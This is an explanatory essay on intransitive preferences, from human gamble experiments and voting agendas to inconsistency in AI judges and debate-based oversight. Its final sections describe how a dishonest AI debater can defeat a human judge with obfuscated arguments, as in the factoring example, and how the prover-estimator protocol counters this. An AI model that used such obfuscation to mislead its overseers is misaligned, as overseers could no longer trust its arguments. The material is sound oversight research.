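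One participant, for example, usually preferred a 41 percent chance of $400 to a 38 percent chance of $425, and the second to a 35 percent chance of $450, but preferred the third to the first. The cycles typically took this form, with people accepting several small trade-offs and then reversing them all in a single choice.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the strength of a preference at the moment of choice determines how fast the person chooses. That assumption could fail if people quickly pick the larger prize out of habit.

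Reviews of Tversky's experiment still disagree about whether its results replicate. *Risky decision making* reports that recent replications did not reproduce his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many participants made predictably intransitive majority choices. Both could be right, since a person's majority choices can be intransitive even if their preferences never are.

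### Spectrum arguments

In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" may itself be intransitive, in which case even a perfect judge could find a cycle. Their examples use a series of outcomes, each only slightly different from the one before. A series might start with a mild ache that lasts for 560 trillion years. Each step makes the pain 10 percent more intense but halves its duration, which seems to be an improvement. After 49 steps, the pain is more than 100 times as intense and lasts one year. Most people would say that a year of such torture is worse than the mild ache, however long the ache lasts.

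Random error is a poor explanation for this conflict. If badness were intensity times duration, each step would reduce it by a factor of 1.8. With independent errors and a spread of 0.9, the two ends of a 49-step chain would come out in the wrong order only about once in 600,000 attempts.

Someone who trusts the judgment about the ends can reject at least one of the steps. But if the torture is worse than an ache of any length, then somewhere on the spectrum some amount of one pain must be worse than any amount of the next milder one. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a general result that implies this. It is hard to believe that a 10 percent difference in intensity could matter so much.

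The weaker claim that the torture is worse than this particular ache does not require a sharp break. Suppose the torture is 1,000 times as bad. Each step could then make things 15 percent worse, and a judge who saw each step as a 10 percent improvement would be off by a factor of only 1.27 per step. The philosophers Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve suggest that people may make such an error by treating a small difference in intensity as negligible and comparing only the durations, much as Tversky's participants ignored small differences in probability.

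Others trust the steps and accept the conclusion that the ache is worse. Alastair Norcross, for example, has argued that enough headaches could be worse than a death. The ache in this example lasts about 40,000 times the age of the universe, and nobody can imagine that well enough to judge it. Critics reply that imagining it better wouldn't help, because the ache never becomes more than an ache.

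Rachels and Temkin keep all the judgments and give up transitivity. Temkin argues that different considerations can matter for different pairs. Duration may be decisive between two similar pains, while intensity is decisive between torture and an ache. On this view, no scale could represent the values even if every judgment were correct. A person with these preferences might pay a little for each improvement along the spectrum, and then pay again to get back to the start. John Broome objects that transitivity is part of what a comparative such as "better than" means, as it is for "heavier than". Defenders of intransitivity answer that this assumes the point in dispute.

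One way to keep transitivity is to treat "better than" as vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, one of the 49 steps may not be an improvement, even though nobody can say which. Some neighbouring outcomes may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In that case, we can't infer from the steps how the first and last outcomes compare. Defenders of either view still have to explain why every step looks like a clear improvement.

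Philosophers therefore disagree about what a reviewer should do when a chain of local judgments conflicts with a direct comparison. The reviewer should trust the direct comparison if the local judgments share a small error, but should trust the chain if the mind can't grasp the items at its ends. If Temkin is right, neither the local judgments nor the direct comparison needs correcting, and the mistake was to combine the local judgments at all.

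### Steering a series of votes

In a group, whoever controls the order of the comparisons can use such cycles. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are setting the foundation's budgets for health and research. In millions of pounds, Ann wants 100 for each, Ben wants 140 for health and 100 for research, and Cara wants 100 for health and 140 for research. Each votes for the proposal closer to their ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of the two budgets. The chair starts with 110 for each budget and puts one new proposal at a time to a vote against the latest winner.

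| Health, research | Distance from Ann's ideal | From Ben's | From Cara's | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110 | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| 129, 129 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Cara |
| 129, 72 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ann and Ben |
| 167, 110 | 67.7 | 28.8 | 73.4 | Ben and Cara |
| 34, 110 | 66.8 | 106.5 | 72.5 | Ann and Cara |

Every change gives two people a small gain, and most changes give the third a large loss. After four votes, all three are much further from their ideals than at the start.

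In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey generalized this to cases where voters judge options by distance, as here, and no option can survive a vote against every other. A series of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to other continuous preferences, as long as no two voters have the same preferences over any region, however small. McKelvey notes that the votes can even end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

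The theorem needs at least two dimensions. If the panel were choosing only one budget, the median voter's ideal would beat every other proposal, assuming an odd number of voters who each prefer the closer option. In two dimensions, an unbeaten point exists only if every median line passes through it. A median line is one with no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. This can happen if, for example, one voter's ideal is at the centre and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it, but a small change in one ideal can then leave no unbeaten point.

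According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), the chair must also know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different they are. The voters must judge each pair sincerely, without planning ahead, and respond to tiny differences. In the first vote above, for example, Ben changes the budget to bring it just 0.6 closer to his ideal.

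The chair's power also depends on how close the group is to having an unbeaten point. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If the yolk's radius is r, k votes can move the outcome at most 2kr further from the yolk's centre. In the example, r is 11.7, so four votes could move the budget outward by at most 94, and the chair moved it 75. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideals in most larger groups, so reaching an extreme outcome would take many votes. Moving towards the centre never takes more than two votes.

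Procedural rules can limit the chair further. If the original budget has to enter the last vote, the final proposal must beat it directly, and the proposal of 34 and 110 would lose by three votes to none. Limiting the size of each change also makes it harder to move away from the centre. Suppose the yolk has a radius of 1 and each proposal can differ from the last winner by at most 6. At a distance of 10 from the centre, one vote can move the outcome outward less than a third as far as it could without this limit, and at a distance of 30 only a tenth as far.

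### Repeating the questions

Collecting more answers helps distinguish a real cycle from noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose a reviewer judges A to be worth twice B, B twice C, and C twice A, and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 in natural log units. The chain makes A worth 4 times C, while the direct judgment makes it worth half of C, so they disagree by a factor of 8. After one answer to each question, this could easily be noise, since the log discrepancy is 2.08 and its standard deviation is 1.56. If the averages still disagree by a factor of 8 after 100 answers to each question, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.16 and noise is no longer a plausible explanation. If the reviewer had a consistent scale, the two estimates would have converged as the answers accumulated.

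Least squares would rate all three items as equal. Treating the disagreement as noise would give these ratings an estimated error of only about 10 percent, although the reviewer consistently judges every pair to differ by a factor of two. The Hodge decomposition would show that the judgments are entirely cyclic, and a model that scores pairs instead of single items could describe them, but neither would determine which item the foundation should fund.

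The damage a cycle does depends on where it is. A cycle among closely ranked items, which Jiang and colleagues consider less serious, leaves the order of distant items intact. With Tversky's gambles and the spectrum of pains, neighbours are easy to order and the conflict arises when the two ends are compared, which is the comparison people use a chain to make.

A foundation that suspects a cycle can commit to an order of comparisons before anyone gives an answer. This would stop anyone from choosing the order that produces the result they want, but it would not make the result more correct.

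## Inconsistency measured in AI judges

Inconsistency is easier to measure in AI judges than in people, because a researcher can give a language model the same comparison thousands of times, in either order, without its earlier answers affecting later ones. The inconsistency matters because developers use these judges to rank models and to provide feedback for training them.

### Ranking every model against one opponent

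Typically, two models respond to the same instruction, and a third model, the judge, picks the better response. The benchmark AlpacaEval does this for 805 instructions. It compares every model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by how often they win.

This is a star design with the baseline at its centre. It needs few comparisons, but it has no loops, so it cannot reveal an inconsistency. It also relies on transitivity. If model X beats the baseline more often than model Y does, AlpacaEval ranks X above Y, even if the judge would prefer Y's answers to X's when shown both.

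In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They averaged the probability that the judge gave each answer over both orders of presentation, and counted an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie.

Their simpler measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's verdicts about three models fit no ranking, even one with ties. This counts small and large inconsistencies equally, so they added a "soft" measure, which uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each win rate from the other two and averages the gaps between predicted and actual rates. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but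 it won 72 percent.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-4-Turbo: soft measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-3.5-Turbo: soft measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

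GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when all three models were close as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so at a similar rate in every group, perhaps because it could not tell good answers from bad ones in any of them.

Most of these contradictions involve ties. Without the tie band, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. So the judge, like Luce's coffee drinker, was usually undecided about A and B, and about B and C, but preferred A to C. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate doesn't make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined many of its verdicts, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

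### Rankings that change with the baseline

The contradictions largely averaged out over the 805 instructions, and the overall win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contained no cycles. The rankings still depended on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline, only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of models held the same rank in any two of the rankings. Some reshuffling would occur even with a perfectly transitive judge, because close models can swap places by chance and weak models win too rarely against a strong baseline to be told apart.

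The alternative is a round-robin, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model combines the results. The round-robin raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. This correlation measures how closely two rankings agree on the order of pairs. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the number ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13.

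Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, AlpacaEval put 35 pairs in the wrong order. Correcting this bias therefore helped more than adding all the extra comparisons.

A full round-robin takes many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament in which each new model is compared first with a random opponent and then with opponents close to its estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five sets of comparisons instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

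### Position bias

AI judges often favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When all three models were closely matched, GPT-4-Turbo gave consistent preferences on 217 of the 805 instructions, meaning that changing the order of the answers did not alter its preference for any of the three pairs. Its preferences contradicted each other on only one of those 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the other 588 (11 percent). With GPT-3.5-Turbo, changing the order flipped at least one preference on more than 96 percent of instructions.

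Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 percent, compared with showing each pair once in a random order. It did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. If a judge gives whichever answer appears first a nearly 100 percent chance of being better, averaging the two orders puts each answer close to 50 percent, which creates a tie that may conflict with the other verdicts.

Changing the prompt had mixed effects. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict, the number of instructions free of position flips rose from 217 to 301, but the number with contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. This is possibly because a judge's verdicts are firmer after reasoning, so opposite verdicts cancel to an almost exact tie. Giving the judge a checklist without asking for reasoning reduced the number with contradictions only slightly, from 68 to 64. Combining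 reasoning, a checklist and permission to declare ties led to contradictions in 193 instructions, the most of any prompt.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Among the pairs where reversing the order changed its verdict, it favoured the first item 97 percent of the time for school texts but only 3 percent for essays. A correction estimated on one task would have made the verdicts on the other worse, whereas showing each pair in both orders works for either task.

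### Whether newer judges produce fewer cycles

Brocai and Becker tested six small models from three families, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts and 200 essays. After combining the verdicts from both presentation orders, they found firm cycles in 0.0 percent of triads for every judge. Contradictions involving ties remained in about 4 to 29 percent of triads. Their rate closely tracked how often a judge's verdict flipped when the order changed.

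Some AI judges still produce firm cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

These rates are hard to compare, because a low rate could mean a better judge or just easier comparisons. Even a judge with a perfectly transitive scale will produce cycles by chance if the items are close. Suppose three answers are equally spaced on a Bradley-Terry scale. If the judge picks the better of two neighbours 95 percent of the time, about 0.5 percent of its triads will be cycles, compared with 21 percent if it picks the better one 62 percent of the time.

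In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 judges an easy and a hard set of answers to the same 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the six answers to each question in the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard set. The table shows how often reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
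|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People (a sample of 50 questions) | 15% | 33% |

The human figures are not quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so disagreement between people counts as inconsistency. Difficulty matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Gemini-2.5-Pro was less consistent on the hard set than the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B was on the easy set.

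Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to give a coherent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.1. Every flipped pair needs at least one change, and a quarter of the 15 pairs flipped, so flipped pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. Order effects and randomness therefore explain nearly all of the measured inconsistency, though some cycles may go uncounted because fixing a flipped pair can also break a cycle.

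When the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, the flips fell by 16 percent and the changes needed fell by 11 percent. The researchers infer that without a fixed rubric, judges shift their criteria from pair to pair, as Tversky's participants did with his gambles. More reasoning also helped in their test of gpt-oss-120b, though it had not helped in the earlier test with GPT-4-Turbo.

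An average can also hide a few documents on which a judge is very inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33 and 50 percent of documents had at least one cycle. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triads (30.4 percent) were cyclic, while random choices would produce 14 on average. Removing the cycles barely improved the overall ranking of the summarization systems, so counting cycles is more useful for finding documents on which the judge is unreliable.

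Pokharel and colleagues conclude from earlier work that intransitivity is common and is worse in weaker judges. The newer results suggest that it now consists mostly of ties and order effects between close items. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and stronger judges may face harder comparisons.

Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78 percent of pairs of school texts when the order of the two texts changed. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the human one, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across all 12 combinations of judge and task, consistency on pairs that people rated far apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

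### Scores that disagree with choices

A judge can also score each answer separately, which avoids cycles because numbers always have an order. But the scores may conflict with the same judge's choices when it compares two answers directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts in 23 to 37 percent of pairs for four judges using a five-point scale. GPT-4o's rate was 28 percent.

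Many of these conflicts are mild, since the count includes pairs where the judge gave both answers the same score but still preferred one. A five-point scale makes such ties likely. Suppose a judge assigns each of two answers a 60 percent probability of a 4, and assigns the remaining 40 percent to a 5 for one answer and a 3 for the other. The most probable score for both answers is 4, so both get a 4, although their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

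Wang and colleagues therefore use the expected score and have the judge rate on a 100-point scale, which reduced the conflicts to between 15 and 29 percent. For pairwise choices, they add up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner. The share of four-answer sets in which GPT-4o contradicted itself fell from 11.7 to 2.8 percent. Its agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 78.7 to 81.5 percent, so most of its errors remained.

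AI judges' scores agree with their choices less often when the comparison is harder. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its choices on 78 percent of easy pairs and 42 percent of hard ones.

### Whether models have coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models have coherent preferences of their own by having them choose between possible outcomes. The probability of a cycle fell with model size, to below 1 percent for the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

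These results depend partly on the method. Mazeika and colleagues average each comparison over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks option A appears indifferent. Their 500 outcomes also vary widely, and cycles are rare when most comparisons are easy.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity. They analysed the two orders of presentation separately, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model.

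A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, but in only eight did the model give at least 90 percent probability to every choice the ranking implied. A mixture of changing rankings, which Regenwetter and colleagues used to explain human choices, fitted only 13 sets. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, the model Grok moved emotional harm from sixth place to first and loyalty from last to third.

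When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets, so averaging over different questions can create a ranking that the model never used. This objection applies only partly to Mazeika and colleagues, because they average two orders of the same question. The five models also answered without reasoning first, and might have been more consistent if they had reasoned.

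The multiples are more fragile than the order. To find how a model trades off lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to its utility for N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

They then calculate an exchange rate between lives in two countries, which is the ratio of the numbers of lives that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. If both countries have the same slope a, the log of the exchange rate is the difference between their values of b, divided by a. A small slope therefore magnifies errors. If a is 0.2, a difference of 0.46 produces a tenfold exchange rate, and an error of 0.1 in that difference changes the rate by a factor of 1.65. Critics who reworded the question found much weaker preferences between nationalities in GPT-4o. The rates also moved closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

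In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested magnitudes directly by giving six models a description of a person's preferences and asking for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions were about the most the person would pay for an item, and others were about how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find it as good as another.

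Dollar differences should add up along a chain of comparisons. If raising flight B's price by $50 would make it only as good as A, and raising C's price by $30 would make it only as good as B, then raising C's price by $80 should make it only as good as A. Ford and colleagues checked such chains against direct comparisons, and checked both against prices given for single items. They found large inconsistencies, mainly between the comparisons and the single-item prices. Repeating the questions did not remove the inconsistencies, because they were biases in the average answers.

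### Removing cycles or modelling them

Developers who train models on pairwise judgments must decide how to handle cycles in the data. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes them by finding groups of answers linked by cycles, ranking the answers in each group by their number of wins, and discarding any judgment that disagrees with this ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three answers tie in the ranking with one win each, so the method discards all three judgments.

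The filtering kept about 80 percent of the data. The researchers trained one judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. In the test, 64 percent of answers belonged to a group with contradictions for the first judge, compared with 51 percent for the second. These figures are much higher than the rates for triads because one flipped verdict can put many answers in such a group. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percent, which again suggests that consistency is easier to improve than accuracy.

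Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycles and model them separately. The log odds that answer i beats answer j are

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j.

The rewards r form an ordinary Bradley-Terry scale. The last term represents cycles. It uses a vector v for each answer and a matrix W that makes the term change sign when the two answers swap places. In the simplest case, each v is a direction on a circle, and the term is the sine of the angle between the two directions. Three answers with equal rewards, spaced 120 degrees apart, each beat the next one around the circle 70 percent of the time. A fourth answer with a reward 2 points higher beats all three at least 73 percent of the time.

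Huang and colleagues prove that an earlier model, which used only the cyclic term, cannot represent every possible cycle together with an answer that beats everything in the cycle, with vectors of any fixed length. Their combined model did better than either part alone on a standard test of preference models, by about 1.2 percent with one small base model. In training, they aim for a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. For three answers in a perfect cycle, this means giving each one a third of the time.

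The two methods assume different causes of cycles. Yu and colleagues attribute cycles to ambiguous or poor-quality judgments, and so assume they contain nothing worth learning. Huang and colleagues treat cycles as a real feature of varied human preferences. This is plausible when many people supply the judgments, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent (the Condorcet paradox).

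The evidence suggests that most contradictions in AI judges' comparisons come from order effects and ties rather than from real cyclic preferences. Discarding data is a crude remedy, since adding up the judge's probabilities over both orders removes many of these contradictions without losing any comparisons. A developer could test whether a cycle is real by reversing the order of the options and rewording the question. If the cycle keeps its direction, deleting it would remove a real preference.

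### Panels of similar judges

Another common remedy is to ask several models and take a majority vote. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If k judges have equally noisy errors and the correlation between any two is φ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and he counted an error when a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. However many judges joined at the same correlation, the panel could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

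Judges from one family may share more of their training, and so more of their mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the same as for the most similar pair in Kohli's panel, nine of them would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges.

The same arithmetic applies to ratio judgments. With a spread of 0.9 per judge, nine independent judges would typically be off by a factor of 1.35. With a correlation of 0.391, they would be off by a factor of 1.84, and adding more judges would never bring the error below a factor of 1.76.

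Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes in another standard way, closed at most 11 percent of that gap. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues found that panels were usually 2 to 15 percent more consistent than their best member, but a panel can be consistent and wrong if its judges share an error.

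Choosing judges from different families does not reliably solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. On one dataset, the correlation between errors was 0.19 higher within families than between them, but on another it was 0.08 lower. A developer would need to measure the correlation on the task itself, using answers whose quality is already known.

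Shared errors are especially harmful when the judge resembles the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 medical studies that used AI judges. In 27 of them, every judge came from the GPT family, and only three studies tested for position bias.

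## Oversight that splits a question into parts

An AI judge that compares two answers has to understand both in full. If an answer is too long or too hard for that, an overseer can split the question into smaller ones and keep splitting until each is simple enough to judge. This makes a tree, with the original question at the root and the smallest questions at the leaves. A person answers only the smallest questions, which are local comparisons, and a rule combines those answers level by level into an answer to the original question.

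A question can be split into very small parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a long computation is correct, which splits into one claim about each half of the steps. For a computation of a million steps, 20 rounds of halving lead to claims about single steps.

Judging a million leaves is impractical, so in debate a human judges only one. One AI system defends an answer and splits it into parts, and another picks the part it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed part until they reach a leaf, where the human decides which system is right. For example, one system might write a change to a large program and the other might review it. The reviewer objects to one function, then to one library call inside it, and the human only has to check which version of the library is installed.

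### How errors in the parts combine

Suppose a conclusion holds only if all k of its parts hold, and the judge of each part errs with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If judges independently have a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each sound part, the chance that they reject at least one is 64 percent for 20 parts and 99.4 percent for 100. An overseer who requires every part to pass would therefore reject most sound arguments with 20 or more parts. To keep the risk at 5 percent with 100 parts, the judges could wrongly reject only about one sound part in 2,000.

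The overseer rarely accepts an unsound argument. If one of 20 parts is false, the overseer accepts the conclusion only by missing that part and passing the other 19, which happens 1.9 percent of the time. The overseer accepts a sound argument 36 percent of the time, or 19 times as often. This ratio, (1 − p)/p, is the same for any number of parts, so acceptance is always as informative as one judgment. But with 100 parts, the overseer would accept only 0.6 percent of sound arguments.

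A reader can make far more errors and still identify the majority correctly when its margin is large. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and a reader independently misclassifies each study with probability 0.2. On average, about 59 studies will seem to support the drug, with a standard deviation of 4. The reader will get the majority wrong about 0.6 percent of the time.

Errors can still build up in debate, even though the human judges only one leaf, because the challenger chooses that leaf. If the challenger can predict the human's mistakes, it can search the whole tree for a true step that the human will reject. If the human would wrongly reject each step with probability p, the chance that the tree contains such a step is again 1 − (1 − p)^k.

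Judging a step out of context is also hard. The research organisation Ought (2020) showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Judgments of the whole claim were no better than chance, and splitting the argument into a tree of steps with one or two levels improved on that. But participants often disagreed about individual steps, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the combined verdict as unreliable.

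The same paper calculates how many small checks a fallible person would need. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule breaks any of 100 requirements, and checks requirements at random. If one is broken and the organiser gets 90 percent of checks right, each check has a 0.9 percent chance of finding the broken requirement. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5 percent takes 332 checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Either way, the organiser has many chances to reject a good schedule by mistake.

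Small checks do better when each one tests the whole claim. Someone can test a claimed product of two matrices by applying both sides of the equation to a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a person who spends the same effort multiplying the matrices in full. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product is slightly lower, at 91 percent instead of 94. These figures depend on how hard the paper assumes each task is. Halving the assumed difficulty of full multiplication reduces its risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.4 percent.

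### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can mislead even a perfect human judge by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the standard example is factoring.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 300 digits each, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

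Nine of the ten claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but has no known efficient way to find out which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten, and the guessing and splitting repeat for about 300 rounds. The chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10^300. If the honest debater ever guesses wrong, the debate ends with a number that doesn't divide x. The human correctly confirms this and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

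The human can't solve this by siding with a debater who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about any sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not confined to number theory.

One earlier protocol avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument. A programmer would then have to explain every piece of the code in advance, in enough detail to answer any objection. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that the human looks at only a small part of the argument.

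### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which a prover defends an answer and an estimator acts as the challenger. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q smaller ones.
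3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the smaller questions.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller questions, and they repeat the process from step 2. After the last split, a human answers the remaining question, and this answer replaces the random draw.

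The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to, which is consistent with its estimate that x is not prime. The prover then has to choose a range to which the estimator has assigned a 90 percent chance of containing no factors. If the prover claims that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time (before the protocol scales the stakes), which averages to zero. The prover can't gain from its obfuscated argument because it can't locate the flaw either.

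### Stability

An estimator can also use small probabilities of error to attack a sound argument. If a conclusion depends on ten true parts, the estimator can say that one of them is false without saying which. The estimate for each part is then off by only 10 percentage points, but together the estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly wrong.

The protocol therefore needs a limit on how much the combining rule can magnify errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

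ρε.

This must hold no matter how the errors in different parts are related. An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the mistake by using each part's overall probability of being wrong.

If a conclusion needs q parts and all of them are true, ρ = q. The conclusion is most likely to be wrong when no two parts are ever wrong together, because their error rates then add up. With ten parts and a 5 percent error rate for each, the conclusion would be wrong 50 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent if the errors were independent.

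When two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion, ρ = 4. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If a different random quarter of the supporting studies fails each time, each is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion is always wrong, so its error probability is four times that of each supporting study. By the same reasoning, when a share s of a large number of studies supports the conclusion, ρ = s/(s − 1/2).

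| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| All of q parts must hold, and all do | q |
| All of q parts must hold, and exactly one does not | 1 |
| Majority, with every study in support | 2 |
| Majority, with two-thirds in support | 4 |
| Majority, with 55 percent in support | 11 |

Stability describes the worst case, which can be far from the typical one. In the example of 99 studies, a 20 percent error rate made the majority wrong 0.6 percent of the time when the errors were independent. If the errors occur together in the most damaging way, the same rate can make the majority wrong 78 percent of the time.

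### What the protocol guarantees

Suppose an honest prover can answer every question in its argument correctly, each split is ρ-stable, and the tree has d levels of splitting. The prover's expected payoff is then at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

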